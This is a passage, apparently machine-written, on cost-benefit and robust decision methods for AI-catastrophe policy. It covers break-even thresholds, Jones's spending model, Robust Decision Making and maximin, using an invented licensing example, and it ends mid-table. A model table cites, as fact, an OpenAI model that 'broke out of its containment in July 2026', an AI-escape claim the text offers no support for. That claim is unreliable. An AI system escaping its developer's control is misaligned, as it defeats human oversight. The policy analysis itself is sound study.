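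The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the harm. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. At $10 million per death, the loss is $3,400 trillion, and licences beat no new rule if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.0035%. They beat the package if it is above about 0.0043%, so they would be the better choice even at the low-risk adviser's estimate of 0.01%.

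But the advisers estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people, and a catastrophe that kills 340 million should be less likely. If it is 340 times less likely, the case for licences is no stronger. Raising the assumed harm without lowering its probability can make almost any policy pass a break-even test.

### Why a threshold can be more useful than an estimate

To choose between two policies, a government only needs to know which side of the break-even point the probability is on. The low-risk and middle advisers disagree by a factor of 100, but both give figures below 1.5%, so neither would choose licences over the package. The government can therefore decide about licences without settling their dispute. It does need to know whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%, and it should look for evidence that distinguishes the two.

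A threshold also lets people who disagree about the risk use the same analysis. A legislator who accepts the other figures and votes for licences instead of the package is treating the risk as higher than 1.5%, and colleagues can ask why.

The analyst can solve for other unknowns in the same way. If the probability is 1%, licences would have to remove 69% of the risk, rather than 50%, or cost no more than $41 billion to do as well as the package. Officials usually know more about what a rule costs than about the chance of a catastrophe, so the cost question may be easier to answer.

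Break-even analysis does not settle the matter when credible estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, as they do here. The threshold itself can also be very uncertain. Growiec and Prettner put the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI at 0.28% in one scenario, compared with 45% and 0.001% under other assumptions. An analyst who publishes a break-even probability should therefore show how much it varies with the other inputs.

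### Circular A-4

US agencies already have instructions for this kind of analysis in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on assessing the costs and benefits of major regulations. Under the 2003 version, an agency that expects important effects it cannot quantify should carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, estimating how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The agency should also vary its assumptions, one at a time or several together, to find the values at which the conclusion changes. For rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year, it must formally analyze the probabilities.

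The Office of Management and Budget lowered its standard discount rate to 2% in its November 2023 revision of Circular A-4. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. The change matters for slow-acting policies, because a benefit ten years away keeps 82% of its value at a 2% rate but only 51% at 7%. Economists still debate the guidance. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) draws on his comments as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft and supports revision with some caveats.

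The circular governs how agencies analyse rules, but Congress can set a different test in law. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) gives an example. The Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health benefits. The legal test therefore did not change in January 2026, when the EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty.

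Break-even analysis is a better response to that uncertainty than leaving out the monetary value. The agency could calculate how many deaths and illnesses a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost, and readers could judge whether that number was plausible. An agency regulating AI could do the same with the probability of a catastrophe.

### How Jones arrives at 15.8% of GDP

The invented government chooses among three options. Jones lets society choose any level of spending, so he looks for the point where one more dollar for safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. At that point

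s / (1 − s) = ε × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, ε is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk that remains. V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average American consumption. Jones first uses deliberately low figures, with ε at 0.01 and δ at 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so society should spend almost 2% of GDP on safety.

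For a fuller answer he has to specify how the risk responds to spending. If society spends a share s of GDP each year for T years, his formula amounts to

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending (1% in his main settings), φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove (0.5), and ξ is the fraction of that share that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5). Each year's worth of GDP therefore halves whatever is left of the removable risk.

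Jones also sets risk aversion (η) at 2 and discounts the future by 1% a year. He lowers the value of a life because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, and he gives no weight to future generations. With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years this comes to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

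The first part of this spending reduces risk much more than the last. With these settings, the first 1% of GDP removes 6.7% of the removable risk, while raising spending from 14.8% to 15.8% of GDP removes only another 2.4%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar spent would bring less than a dollar of benefit. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × T × W < 1, where W is the value of the lives at risk. On his main settings, the product is 3. The exact condition replaces ξ with −ln(1 − ξ), which raises the product to about 4.2. With everything else unchanged, the baseline risk would therefore have to fall from 1% to about 0.24% before spending nothing became best.

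That break-even point falls between the forecasts of two groups in the 2022 tournament. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would imply about 0.05% per decade, and the AI experts' 3% about 0.4%. Under Jones's main settings, a government would spend nothing if it trusted the superforecasters and several percent of GDP if it trusted the experts.

These figures come from a draft dated March 2025. Jones's August 2025 slides have the same inputs and simulation results. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), has the same main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

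### Changing one input, several inputs, or all of them

Jones checks his result in two ways. The first is a one-way sensitivity analysis, in which he changes one input and keeps the others at their main settings. The table shows the best annual spending as a share of GDP.

| Input (main setting) | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 8.3% (risk of 0.5%) | 23.2% (risk of 2%) |
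| Share of the risk that spending can remove (50%) | 5.9% (share of 20%) | 20.8% (share of 80%) |
| Removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (50%) | 7.2% (20% eliminated) | 12.5% (80% eliminated) |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | 8.3% ($5 million) | 20.2% ($15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 16.9% (5 years) | 10.2% (20 years) |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money then removes most of the removable risk. When Jones also counts one future generation as large as the present population, the best budget rises to 29.5%.

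Spending stays above 5% of GDP in every case, so the result is robust to each of these changes on its own. A one-way analysis cannot show what happens when two assumptions are wrong together. Suppose that spending can remove only 20% of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of that removable part. Either change alone leaves a budget of 5.9% or 7.2%. With both, Jones's exact condition gives about 0.55, which is below 1, so the best budget is zero. A joint sensitivity analysis, which changes several inputs at once, would show this.

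For his second check, Jones runs a simulation 10 million times, varying all five inputs at once. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, the effect of a year's GDP from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years.

| Simulation | Average best budget | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with zero |
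|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the main simulation, fewer than 2% of the runs gave a budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. The rest gave either no budget or a very large one.

The 8.1% is the average of millions of budgets, each of which is right for someone who knows the inputs exactly. A government that does not know the inputs has to choose one budget for all the possibilities, so it should average the remaining risk at each spending level over the runs and then find the level that gives the best result. With Jones's formula and ranges, that level is between 10% and 11% of GDP. The runs in which spending is useless lower it, but not to zero.

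The simulation's result also depends on how the inputs are drawn. Jones treats every value in a range as equally likely, so only about 12% of the draws put the risk below the 0.24% break-even point. Someone unsure of the risk's order of magnitude might instead treat a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% as about as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%. Drawing the risk this way from 0.01% to 2% would put about 60% of the draws below the break-even point.

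Jones also draws each input independently of the others, which is hard to defend. If advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control, the risk will probably be high and spending will probably remove less of it. The average removable risk is 0.5 percentage points with independent draws, but it would be 0.33 points if the highest risks always came with the smallest removable shares.

### From a total budget to a particular measure

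The weakest input is the effect of spending, which Jones had to assume. US GDP is about $31 trillion a year, and no society has spent anything close to that on AI safety. Jones also assumes in his formula that more spending never makes the danger worse. One commenter doubts this in a discussion of his paper under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). The commenter notes that many people in the field accuse one another of increasing the risk, and worries about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do.

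Even if 15.8% were correct, it would not show a legislature which policies to choose. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the development of AI. Jones treats the two as separate, since income in his model does not depend on how much society spends on safety. This is reasonable for a research grant but not for a licence that delays new systems, because most of the licence's harm may be the benefits people lose while they wait. Jones ends his slides by asking which strategies would be effective, and mentions slowing down and focusing on narrow systems, such as those for medical research.

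The model also leaves out who would pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so other countries may leave the spending to it. She compares this with asteroid defence. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower the chance of a devastating impact by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people at risk, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life. Jones's comparable figure, after allowing for ten years of ageing, is $7.5 million.

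If Jones's model used a value of life ten times lower, the best budget on his main settings would be zero. But asteroid spending is weak evidence of how much people value their lives. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, and 9% thought NASA should not do it. She accepts that Jones may be right about what society should spend. Her asteroid comparison is better evidence that governments will not spend that much without some way to share the cost.

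### Average and marginal benefit

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with a list of measures the US government could fund, including vaccine research, a national system for detecting new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people.

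Their calculation has four steps:

1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, out of a population of 330 million.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
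4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, and it would still cover the cost if the package lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. The 7% discount rate is the highest in the 2003 circular, and the 2% rate in the 2023 version would raise the benefit to about $1.04 trillion. When Shulman and Thornley together assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

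As in Jones's model, the size of the risk reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what their estimate means but adds no evidence for it. But they name the measures in the package, so other people can look for evidence, which they can't do for a share of GDP spent on unspecified measures.

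The bigger problem is that a package can pass even if some of its parts are not worth funding. Suppose, to use an invented split, that each half of the package costs $200 billion, but the best half provides $520 billion of the benefit and the other half only $126 billion. The full package has a net benefit of $246 billion, but the best half alone has a net benefit of $320 billion. The government should fund each addition only if its marginal benefit, rather than the package's average benefit, is greater than its cost.

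This matters especially for AI, which makes up very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley put the package's cost at $319.6 billion before rounding up. They allow at most $10 billion each for nuclear risks and for AI safety and governance, while about $300 billion is for defence against biological threats, so the result for the package is mainly about pandemics.

The measures against pandemics also have better evidence behind them. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than these measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

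On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, spending $10 billion on research to reduce AI risk breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe within ten years by about 1 in 65,000. They use an estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, or about 1% per decade, so the research would have to remove only about 0.15% of the decade's risk. Someone who thought the risk was ten times smaller could still support the spending if they believed the research would remove 1.5% of it. This calculation supports inexpensive research, but it doesn't support licences or a ban, which cost much more and work differently.

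### How firm is the case for licences?

The same checks apply to the licences in the invented example. They have a lower expected loss than the reporting package when the probability of the large harm is above 1.475%, and the table shows how this threshold changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Change to the invented example | Probability above which licences beat the package |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
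| Licences cost $90 billion instead of $60 billion | 2.2% |
| Licences remove 30% of the risk instead of 50% | 3.0% |
| Each death counts as $5 million instead of $10 million | 3.0% |
| All three | 8.9% |

Any one of these changes alone leaves the threshold below 3.7%, the average when the three models are equally likely, so the government would still choose licences. With all three, it would choose the package. Licences would then be best only if the high-risk adviser were right, and their advantage over the package in that case would shrink from $341 billion to $11 billion.

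## Testing the comparison under rival models

All the checks on the invented licences assumed that licences make a catastrophe less likely. Jones's simulation has a similar limit. All 10 million runs use a formula in which spending on safety never increases the danger, so more runs would not test whether it could.

Climate economists have worked on this problem for longer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of models that link the economy to the climate, separates three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns a fixed number that nobody knows exactly, such as how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled (probably between 2.5°C and 4°C). Scenario uncertainty concerns paths that the modeller takes from elsewhere, such as population growth. Structural uncertainty concerns the model's equations.

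Changing a model's equations can greatly change its results. In DICE, Nordhaus's model, damage rises smoothly with temperature. Cai reports that when he and two colleagues modelled five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the estimated cost to society of emitting more carbon today rose nearly eightfold. An analyst who varied only the inputs to the original equations would have had no reason to look for that increase.

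Disputes about AI are often structural too. One person may fear that terrorists will misuse an AI system, and another that a system will escape its developer's control. Both might put the risk at 1%, yet a rule requiring checks on who uses a system would help much more against terrorists than against an escape. So people can agree on the probability and still have good reason to disagree about the policy.

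### Building a model set

Each model in the set should cover how the catastrophe would come about, how likely it is under existing law, and how each policy would change that probability. Analysts often vary the danger but keep the policy's effect fixed, as in the invented example so far.

Explanations that people in the dispute hold are a better starting point than a low, a middle and a high number. If the advisers offered only 0.01%, 1% and 10%, nobody could say what evidence would favour one over the others. The table gives each invented model a cause and adds a fourth model, in which licences lead to displacement.

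| Invented model | How the catastrophe would happen | Why it is plausible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | Several separate safeguards all fail | Customers want controllable systems, so developers work on safety anyway | Serious failures in systems that passed their developers' tests |
| Middle | A group uses AI to kill many people | AI may give attackers skills they lack | Trials in which AI gives attackers little help |
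| High-risk | A system escapes control and nobody contains it | An OpenAI model broke out of its containment in July 2026 | Repeated exercises in which developers contain such a system |
| Displacement | As in the high-risk model, but licences push developers to places with weaker safeguards | Rules are hard to apply across borders | Developers who stay when rules tighten, or strong safeguards abroad |

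The same policy can work well under one account and badly under another. In the invented chain of steps for the reporting package, there was an 80% chance that the dangerous system belonged to a developer the package covers. If the attackers in the middle model would probably use an older system that anyone can download, that chance might be only 20%. The package would then remove 2.5% of the risk instead of 10%. (The example keeps the original 10%.)

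The set of rival models should include those that a serious party to the dispute holds and those that would change the ranking of the policies. It need not include every conceivable model. If two models propose the same cause and differ only slightly in their numbers, the analyst can treat them as variants of one model and handle the difference with an ordinary sensitivity analysis.

### Robust Decision Making

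Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called Robust Decision Making for comparing policies across large numbers of possible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, traces it to arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers had two months and knew which forces would fight, but declined, saying their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics should instead have asked whether the simulations could help Britain decide which forces to send.

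In a conventional analysis, people first agree on the probabilities and then rank the policies. Robust Decision Making starts with the policies:

1. The analysts and decision-makers settle on their goals, the policies they will consider and the main uncertainties.
2. They run each policy through many futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails.
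4. They compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses, revise the policies or propose new ones, and test those in the same way.

The third step can turn thousands of results into a short description. In a study of the Colorado River, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested the river's existing management in 23,508 possible futures. They found that supplies to the lower basin were at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the flow also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) People who disagreed about the future climate could all use that result.

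In this method, a policy is robust if it does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any single one.

Lempert illustrates the method with a study of whether governments should subsidise clean energy technology as well as taxing carbon. The researchers compared a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. They simulated businesses that choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. The simulation had 30 uncertain inputs, and the researchers kept only combinations that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. From these they selected 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible. All matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

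The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options. The tax alone was best when new technologies spread easily and climate change did little damage, and the combination was best in most other cases. Where the combination did worse than the tax alone, the difference was small, but it was often much better where it came out ahead. The researchers then used a computer to search for plausible futures that contradicted their conclusion and found none.

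This is good evidence for the combination if the simulation is broadly right. But all 1,611 futures came from the same simulation with different inputs, so running more of them could not reveal an error in an assumption they all shared.

### The 2026 climate study

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, also varied the structure of the models. They took published models apart and recombined the pieces: five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions, and five accounts of the damage from warming. This produced 100 different models.

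For each model, they worked out the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested all 100 paths under all 100 models. They averaged over the uncertain inputs within each model but did not assign probabilities to the models themselves. Instead, they found how far each path could fall short of the best path for the same model, and chose the path whose largest shortfall was smallest. This rule is known as minimax regret.

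The chosen path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the 100 candidate paths do so later, and 30% do so only after 2100. Expected peak warming under the chosen path is between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the model. Across all 10,000 results, expected peak warming reaches as high as 5°C.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best path when all 100 models are equally likely. It ends emissions nearly thirty years later than the robust path. They say the robust path ends emissions sooner because emitting too much costs more than emitting too little. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount costs about four times as much as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. In the worst cases, it costs about fifteen times as much.

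The thirty-year gap comes at least partly from how the researchers chose the two paths, not just from the decision rule. Rennels and colleagues had to pick the robust path from a list of 100 candidates. When they instead chose the candidate with the smallest average regret, it also ended emissions in 2050. With equally likely models, that candidate also has the highest average welfare on the list, because ranking a fixed list by either measure gives the same order. The slower path does better on average only because the researchers could design it freely. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if they had designed both paths freely.

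The conclusion also depends on the components used to build the models. In one of the five accounts of damage, warming slows economic growth, so the losses build up over time. The costliest mistakes come mainly from models that include this account. Both accounts of the cost of cutting emissions come from an older version of DICE and differ only in whether the world can start removing more carbon than it emits after 2050 or after 2100. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that few suitable cost models were available. A wider range might include some in which cutting emissions too fast is the expensive mistake.

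An AI study could easily have the same weakness. If its models included five ways for AI to be dangerous and only one estimate of what regulation costs or achieves, strict rules would look safer than they are.

### Use on AI policy

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used Robust Decision Making to compare AI policies. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 post, proposes doing so and says its author knew of no one working on it. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar proposal. In 2025 RAND said it was using the method in water planning, energy and coastal protection.

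RAND has studied AI policy in other ways. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of a virus that AI had designed. Such exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but these followed one scenario and did not compare policies under rival models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is closer to the aim of Robust Decision Making, because it recommends that the United States prioritise measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

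One obstacle is the shortage of models. Climate economists could combine model components that other researchers had already published and tested against data. AI researchers have only a few formal models of how policies affect the risk, such as models of the race between developers, and no record of catastrophes to test them against. It is therefore more realistic to start with a few clearly described accounts of how a policy might affect the risk than to simulate thousands of futures.

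### Adding displacement to the invented example

In the invented displacement model, the risk under existing law is 10%, as in the high-risk model. Licences still stop activity that accounts for half of the risk at home, or 5 percentage points. But 70% of that activity moves abroad, where it is twice as dangerous. By the earlier formula, the net reduction is 5 × (1 − 0.7 × 2) = −2 points, so licences raise the risk from 10% to 12%. The expected loss is 12% of $10 trillion, or $1,200 billion, and the licences cost another $60 billion. The reporting package gives developers little reason to leave, so it still removes a tenth of the risk.

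The table adds the displacement model to the earlier totals, in billions of dollars.

| Invented model | No new rule | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk (0.01%) | 1 | 1.9 | 60.5 |
| Middle (1%) | 100 | 91 | 110 |
| High-risk (10%) | 1,000 | 901 | 560 |
| Displacement (10%) | 1,000 | 901 | 1,260 |

The last two models give the same probability of catastrophe under existing law, yet licences are the best option in one and the worst in the other. The government would need to find out whether developers would move and how safely they would work in their new location, since better forecasts of the danger would not help it choose between the models.

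The analyst can now look for the conditions in which licences fail, as in the third step of Robust Decision Making. Those conditions depend on d × k, where d is the share of the activity that moves abroad and k is its relative danger there. For each level of risk, the table shows how large d × k can be before the package becomes the better choice.

| Risk under existing law (invented) | Licences beat the package if d × k is below |
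|---|---|
| 1% | Never |
| 2% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.68 |

Licences can therefore be the wrong choice even when they reduce the risk. If the risk is 10% and d × k is 0.8, licences lower it to 9%, but the package does the same for much less money.

The government could also use these results to revise the policy. Suppose it required licences for every company that sells AI services in the country, including those that develop them abroad, and this lowered d × k from 1.4 to 0.5. Licences would then remove a quarter of the risk in the displacement model. If they still cost $60 billion, the total loss would be $810 billion, which is less than the package's $901 billion. The government would have to check whether it could enforce such a rule abroad and how much the rule would cost.

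### How the choice of models can settle the answer

The next table gives the average losses in the invented example, in billions of dollars, when every model in the set has equal weight.

| Models in the set | No new rule | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 367 | 331 | 244 |
| The original three and displacement | 525 | 474 | 498 |
| The same four, with the high-risk model entered twice | 620 | 559 | 510 |

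Licences win with the first and third sets, and the package wins with the second, although the figures within each model stay the same. An official who wanted licences could get that result by leaving out displacement or entering two versions of the high-risk model, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

The simplest protection is to settle the list of models before anyone calculates the losses. Supporters and opponents of each policy should be able to nominate models, and every nomination should meet the same standard of evidence. Whoever proposes the displacement model would have to explain why 70% of the activity would move and why it would be twice as dangerous abroad. Supporters of the high-risk model would have to explain why nobody could contain an escaped system.

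Versions of the same model should share its weight. If the two versions of the high-risk model share a quarter of the total weight, the averages return to those in the second row and the package is the better option.

The analyst should also remove each model in turn and report whether the choice changes. When the four models start with equal weights, removing the low-risk, middle or high-risk model leaves the package as the best option on average, but removing the displacement model makes licences best. If the other three models share the remaining weight equally, licences beat the package as long as the displacement model has less than about a 20% chance of being right. The government should therefore first investigate the dispute over the displacement model. Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* recommends using benefit-cost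 analysis in a similar way, to find which combinations of views most affect the ranking of the options.

Every policy should face at least one model in which it goes wrong. The invented set fails this test, because the package removes a tenth of the risk under all four models. But reports that regulators never check could give people false confidence in a dangerous system. If the package raised a 10% risk to 11% in this way, its total loss would be $1,101 billion, which is worse than no new rule. A fair comparison would include that possibility if there were evidence for it. (The rest of the example leaves it out.)

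Independent teams can look for models that the first group missed. They should not all start from the same software, because they could then repeat the same mistake. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns of this danger when several research groups adapt one shared model.

Adding more models can make the comparison worse, especially if the government wants to avoid the worst outcome in the set. Anyone could then get licences or the package rejected by proposing a model in which that policy triples the risk. The analyst should therefore reject models that lack a plausible causal mechanism or conflict with known facts, and publish the reasons so that the people who proposed them can reply.

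## Choosing when the models favour different policies

In the invented example, each of the three options has the lowest expected loss under at least one model. If the government has to act before it can find out which model is right, it needs a rule for choosing.

### Dominated policies

The least controversial step is to discard any policy that another one dominates. A policy dominates another if it is at least as good under every model and better under at least one. Suppose officials also propose a version of the licences that makes developers file the same documents with two agencies. This version costs $5 billion more and doesn't reduce the risk any further. The original licences dominate it, so the government can drop the two-agency version without knowing which model is right.

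Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers accept this step. But it often rules out very few policies. None of the three original policies dominates another. Existing law remains an option only because it beats the package by $0.9 billion under the low-risk model, although it does $99 billion worse under two others. Licences remain an option only because of their results under the high-risk model.

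When several undominated policies remain, nobody can show that one of them is optimal. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that a planner can at most defend a choice as reasonable under some stated rule. The choice can depend heavily on that rule. For example, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) applies five classical rules to one payoff table and gets five different rankings.

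### Weighting the models

The most familiar rule is to give each model a probability and choose the policy with the lowest average loss. If the government gives the low-risk, middle and high-risk models probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the average loss before accounting for displacement is $140.5 billion under existing law, $127.5 billion with the package and $130.3 billion with licences, so the package is best.

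If the government moves two percentage points of weight from the low-risk model to the high-risk one, the package's average loss rises to $145.4 billion and the licences' to $140.2 billion, which makes licences the best option. Moving just over 0.7 of a point would be enough to make licences best, and no adviser could defend a weight that precisely. The result is so sensitive because the high-risk model accounts for about 71% of the average risk with a tenth of the weight.

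With all four models included, licences have a lower average loss than the package if

341 × h > 58.6 × l + 19 × m + 359 × d

Here h, l, m and d are the weights on the high-risk, low-risk, middle and displacement models. Each number is the difference between the two policies' losses under that model, in billions of dollars. People who cannot give exact weights may still be able to use this condition. For instance, anyone who thinks displacement at least as likely as the high-risk model should prefer the package to licences, whatever they think of the other two. (If they put nearly all the weight on the low-risk model, existing law would be better still.)

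Critics object that the weights given to models often have no basis. Dominitz and Manski raise this objection about researchers who must put probabilities on rival assumptions about missing data. Treating all the models as equally likely does not solve the problem. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls that assumption essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think they are equal.

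Defenders of weights reply that doing without them leads to inconsistent choices. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, conclude that any rule that does not imply probabilities will sometimes break one of the conditions people might expect of a rational choice. This is a drawback of doing without weights, but Savage's theorem doesn't show which weights to use. As Manski notes, the probabilities in Savage's theory come from a person's pattern of choices and need not match anything in the world, so a government could be consistent and still have no evidence for choosing 10% over 12%.

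### Planning for the worst case

A government can avoid weighting the models by judging each policy on its worst result. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) traces this rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work. Economists call it maximin because it maximises the minimum welfare. When outcomes are measured as losses, it means choosing the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

Under the three original models, the largest loss is $1,000 billion with existing law, $901 billion with the package and $560 billion with licences, so the rule selects licences. Adding displacement raises the largest loss from licences to $1,260 billion, so the rule then selects the package.

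Some versions of the precautionary principle rest on worst-case reasoning. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version does not specify which measures to take. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI, arguing that the threat to humanity could, in theory, require precautionary regulation because scientists have not settled whether the threat is real.

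Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects these versions because every option, including inaction, creates some risk and would therefore be forbidden. In the invented displacement model, for example, existing law leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe and licences raise it to 12%, so these versions would forbid both.

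Maximin avoids this paralysis, since some option always has the least bad worst case. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense when three conditions held together:

- people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- they care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to results they could hardly accept.

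The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. He imagines a choice between two gambles, one that gives either $100 or a bullet and one that gives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. A person who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

Sunstein points out that real policies seldom meet the second condition. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice very large gains in income, health and safety. The condition holds better for a reporting package with a net cost of $1 billion, which gives up little, than for a ban on advanced AI, which gives up a great deal. But the package leaves nine tenths of the danger in place, so it does not guarantee the tolerable minimum that Rawls had in mind.

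Economists object that maximin ignores likelihood, and that only someone with an unlimited aversion to risk would follow it. Sunstein replies that when nobody can assign probabilities, there is no likelihood to ignore. He concedes that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can often place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. His reply is therefore of limited use to most governments, which usually have some idea which models are more credible.

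Sunstein also shows how maximin can go wrong when the worst case is mild. Suppose allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin requires the ban. Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions without probabilities.

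A model in which no policy helps can also determine the choice. Suppose an adviser adds an invented model with a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever the government does. The losses are $2,000 billion under existing law, $2,001 billion with the package and $2,060 billion with licences. Maximin now favours existing law, because it saves $1 billion in a world where both policies are useless. (The rest of the example leaves this model out.)

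Maximin can favour the status quo over regulation. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are today and how many would gain from a new policy, but not how much anyone would gain or lose. Maximin then always favours the status quo, even if 99% of people would gain, because the new policy's worst case is worse than the known present. With AI, the danger under existing law is also unknown, so maximin can favour either regulation or the status quo.

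Some arguments for precaution do not require maximin. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. He adds that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Both are reasons to calculate expected loss properly and act on the result. His essay *Maximin* lists four situations in which the rule is attractive, and in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis might already justify eliminating the worst case.

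### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule that Rennels and colleagues used to choose their emissions path. It picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, or shortfall from the best policy under the same model. For the invented example, the regrets in billions of dollars are:

| Invented model | No new rule | Reporting package | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0 | 0.9 | 59.5 |
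| Middle | 9 | 0 | 19 |
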